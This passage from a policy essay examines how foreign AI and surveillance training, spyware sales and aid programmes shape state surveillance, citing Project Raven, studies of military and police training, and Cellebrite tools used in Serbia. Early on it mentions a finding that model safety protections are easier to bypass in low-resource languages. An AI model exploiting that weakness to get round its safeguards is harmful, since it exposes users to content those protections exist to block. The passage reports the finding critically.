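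Reaching 165 countries also proves little, because they must include many governments with opposite policies on surveillance. The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar conclusion about capacity-building in general in a November 2026 brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes. The panel found that figures for computing power, models and training give only a partial picture. It also found that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Officials who learned about AI safety from English examples may therefore overestimate how well a system will protect users at home.

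### Company training and spyware

Companies will train many officials. Nvidia pledged in 2024 to spend $10 million a year on courses for developers in emerging economies, and Microsoft promised digital and AI training for five million people in the Global South over two years. Huawei runs its training centers for similar commercial reasons. Dhanani (2026) observes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that governments can increasingly choose among suppliers as offers from China, India and the Gulf states grow. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa.

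Product training predictably influences what people buy, but its effect on how they use it is uncertain. A course on programming with an American model would be as useful to a censor as to a hospital. A company can set limits in its terms of service, and it can cut off an abusive customer if it runs the model on its own servers. It loses most of that power when the customer downloads an open-weight model, whether the developer is Meta or DeepSeek.

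Firms in democracies also sell tools whose main purpose is surveillance. Feldstein and Brian Kot reported in 2023 that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, had bought commercial spyware or phone-extraction technology since 2011. Firms based in or connected to Israel had supplied 56 of the 74. Spyware reads a target's private messages, so it can do more harm to a single journalist than a street camera can.

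European firms have also sold to China. Amnesty International found in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had supplied facial recognition, cameras or emotion recognition software to Chinese public bodies. The French company, now called Idemia, won a 2015 contract to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's police. Some of the technology in the system that critics accuse China of exporting came from countries with strong privacy laws.

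The EU tightened its export rules in September 2021, letting national authorities require a license for surveillance technology that is not on any control list if they believe a buyer may use it for repression. China's courses have no public equivalent to this condition on use. The rule works only if officials learn of the risk and are willing to block a sale by a company in their own country.

Sometimes people export their skills by working for a foreign government. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of targets including human rights activists and foreign journalists. An American contractor began the work with US government approval before an Emirati company took it over. Three of the former operatives later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal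 charges.

This case closely resembles the reports about Huawei's engineers in Uganda. In both, a government already wanted to watch its critics, and experienced foreigners made it better at doing so. The Americans had spent their careers under laws that restrict spying on citizens, but they still helped a state without such limits. However, American prosecutors eventually acted, while no public inquiry in China has examined the Huawei allegations.

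### Studies of military and police training

No published study has measured whether AI training provided by a democracy changes how the recipient state uses AI. Research on American military training is the closest substitute because it covers decades and the courses' stated aims included teaching respect for human rights and civilian rule.

In *When Human Capital Threatens the Capitol* (2017), Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley examined 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that countries were more likely to have a military coup when the United States had trained more of their officers. They argue that training strengthens the army relative to the government, even when instructors tell officers to obey the government, because a president can divert money or equipment to loyal units but skills stay with the officers who have them.

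Other researchers have found better results. Carol Atkinson, in *Does Soft Power Matter?* (2010), linked military exchanges with the United States to improvements in human rights. That same year, Tomislav Ruby and Douglas Gibler reached a similarly favorable conclusion about professional military education and democracy. These studies have a selection problem, since a government that is already becoming more liberal has good reason to send its officers to American colleges. The coup study has a selection problem too, because Washington may train more officers in unstable countries.

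A later dataset narrowed the disagreement. Theodore McLauchlin, Lee Seymour and Simon Pierre Boulanger Martel collected much fuller records of American training and repeated the coup analysis in 2022. They found a link with coups for only one program, which accounts for a small fraction of the total. The claim that American training causes coups is therefore too broad. A single estimate for Chinese training, which ranges from drug investigation to riot control, calls for the same caution.

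For *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022), Renanah Miles Joyce ran a survey experiment in Liberia's armed forces, which the United States had helped rebuild after a civil war. American instructors teach soldiers both to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders, but these duties can conflict, for instance if a president orders troops to attack a crowd. Joyce found preliminary evidence that such a conflict weakened soldiers' support for human rights and democracy. The effect was strongest among those with the most American training.

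Police reform has had similar difficulties. In 2021 Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues published randomized trials of community policing in six countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Uganda. Foreign donors have long promoted this approach, which brings officers into regular contact with residents. In the trials, it did not increase trust in the police or reduce crime. The researchers pointed to commanders who lost interest, officers who moved to other posts, and shortages of money.

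Training can work in the right conditions. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned police stations in Rajasthan, India, to several reforms. Training in investigation and in dealing with the public made crime victims more satisfied. Reforms that depended on continued cooperation from station chiefs mostly failed. The program was domestic, so it doesn't show what foreign instructors could achieve.

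Several of these findings probably apply to AI. Joyce's result suggests that officers taught to respect privacy may still follow an order to identify protesters, because they have also learned to obey the interior minister. Savage and Caverley's explanation may hold outside armies. A surveillance unit that receives courses and software gains power over the regulator that is supposed to inspect it, unless the regulator gets comparable help. The police trials ran into obstacles such as staff transfers and lack of money, which also stopped Ghanaian farm officials from using what they had learned in China.

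The coup estimates do not apply to technical training programs. Data officials command no troops, and a two-week seminar is much shorter than many military courses. Armies also send promising officers abroad for training, and some of them would have become powerful without it. Moussa Salaou Barmou, one of the generals behind Niger's coup, had trained in the United States, but he also commanded the country's special forces.

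American law puts one condition on this kind of training. The Leahy Law bars the State and Defense departments from assisting a foreign unit if there is credible evidence that it has committed gross human rights violations, such as torture or murder. Warrantless face searches would not normally count as such violations, and the law does not cover software sales by private companies. It also restricts who can attend training but not what is taught. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that neither department had evaluated whether its human rights training worked.

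### Whether rights-based programs lead to rights-respecting use

The strongest evidence of European influence comes from laws. Kenya's 2019 data protection law closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, including a duty to assess risky projects in advance. Kenya's High Court relied on that duty when it ruled against the digital identity card. Serbia's privacy law is also largely modeled on the European one, and its data protection commissioner used it to reject the police's assessment of their facial recognition plan.

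Training was probably a minor cause of Serbia's and Kenya's data protection laws. Serbia wants to join the EU and must adopt its rules to do so. Kenya's companies handle European data, and European rules restrict transfers to countries with weak data protection. China's seminars offer no comparable reward for copying Chinese law, which may help explain why the new African AI rules contain so much European wording.

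Okolo and Raji report critics' concern that European-style rules can fit poorly with the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of countries that copy them. A regulator with few staff may spend its time on company paperwork and never inspect a police database. The government could then point to its modern privacy law when foreigners ask about surveillance.

In Serbia, police and intelligence officers used phone-cracking equipment from a rights-based program against journalists and activists, even though the country had most of the right rules. The equipment came from the Israeli company Cellebrite. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Norway had paid for it and that UNOPS, a UN agency that manages projects, had arranged the purchase. The equipment was part of a package to help Serbia meet the requirements for joining the EU. Norway's government called the findings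 alarming and said it would raise them with Serbia and UNOPS.

The aid involved a democratic donor, a UN agency and a candidate for EU membership, but the Serbian police still used the equipment on people who had committed no crime. The donors had treated it as a tool for investigating crime, which it also was. Nobody outside the police checked each search, so the purpose stated in the aid agreement did little to restrain an officer searching a journalist's phone.

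Cellebrite stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products in February 2025, two months after Amnesty International reported finding traces of them on phones it had examined. Cellebrite sells its software under license, so it could have done this from the start, but it acted only after the outside investigation.
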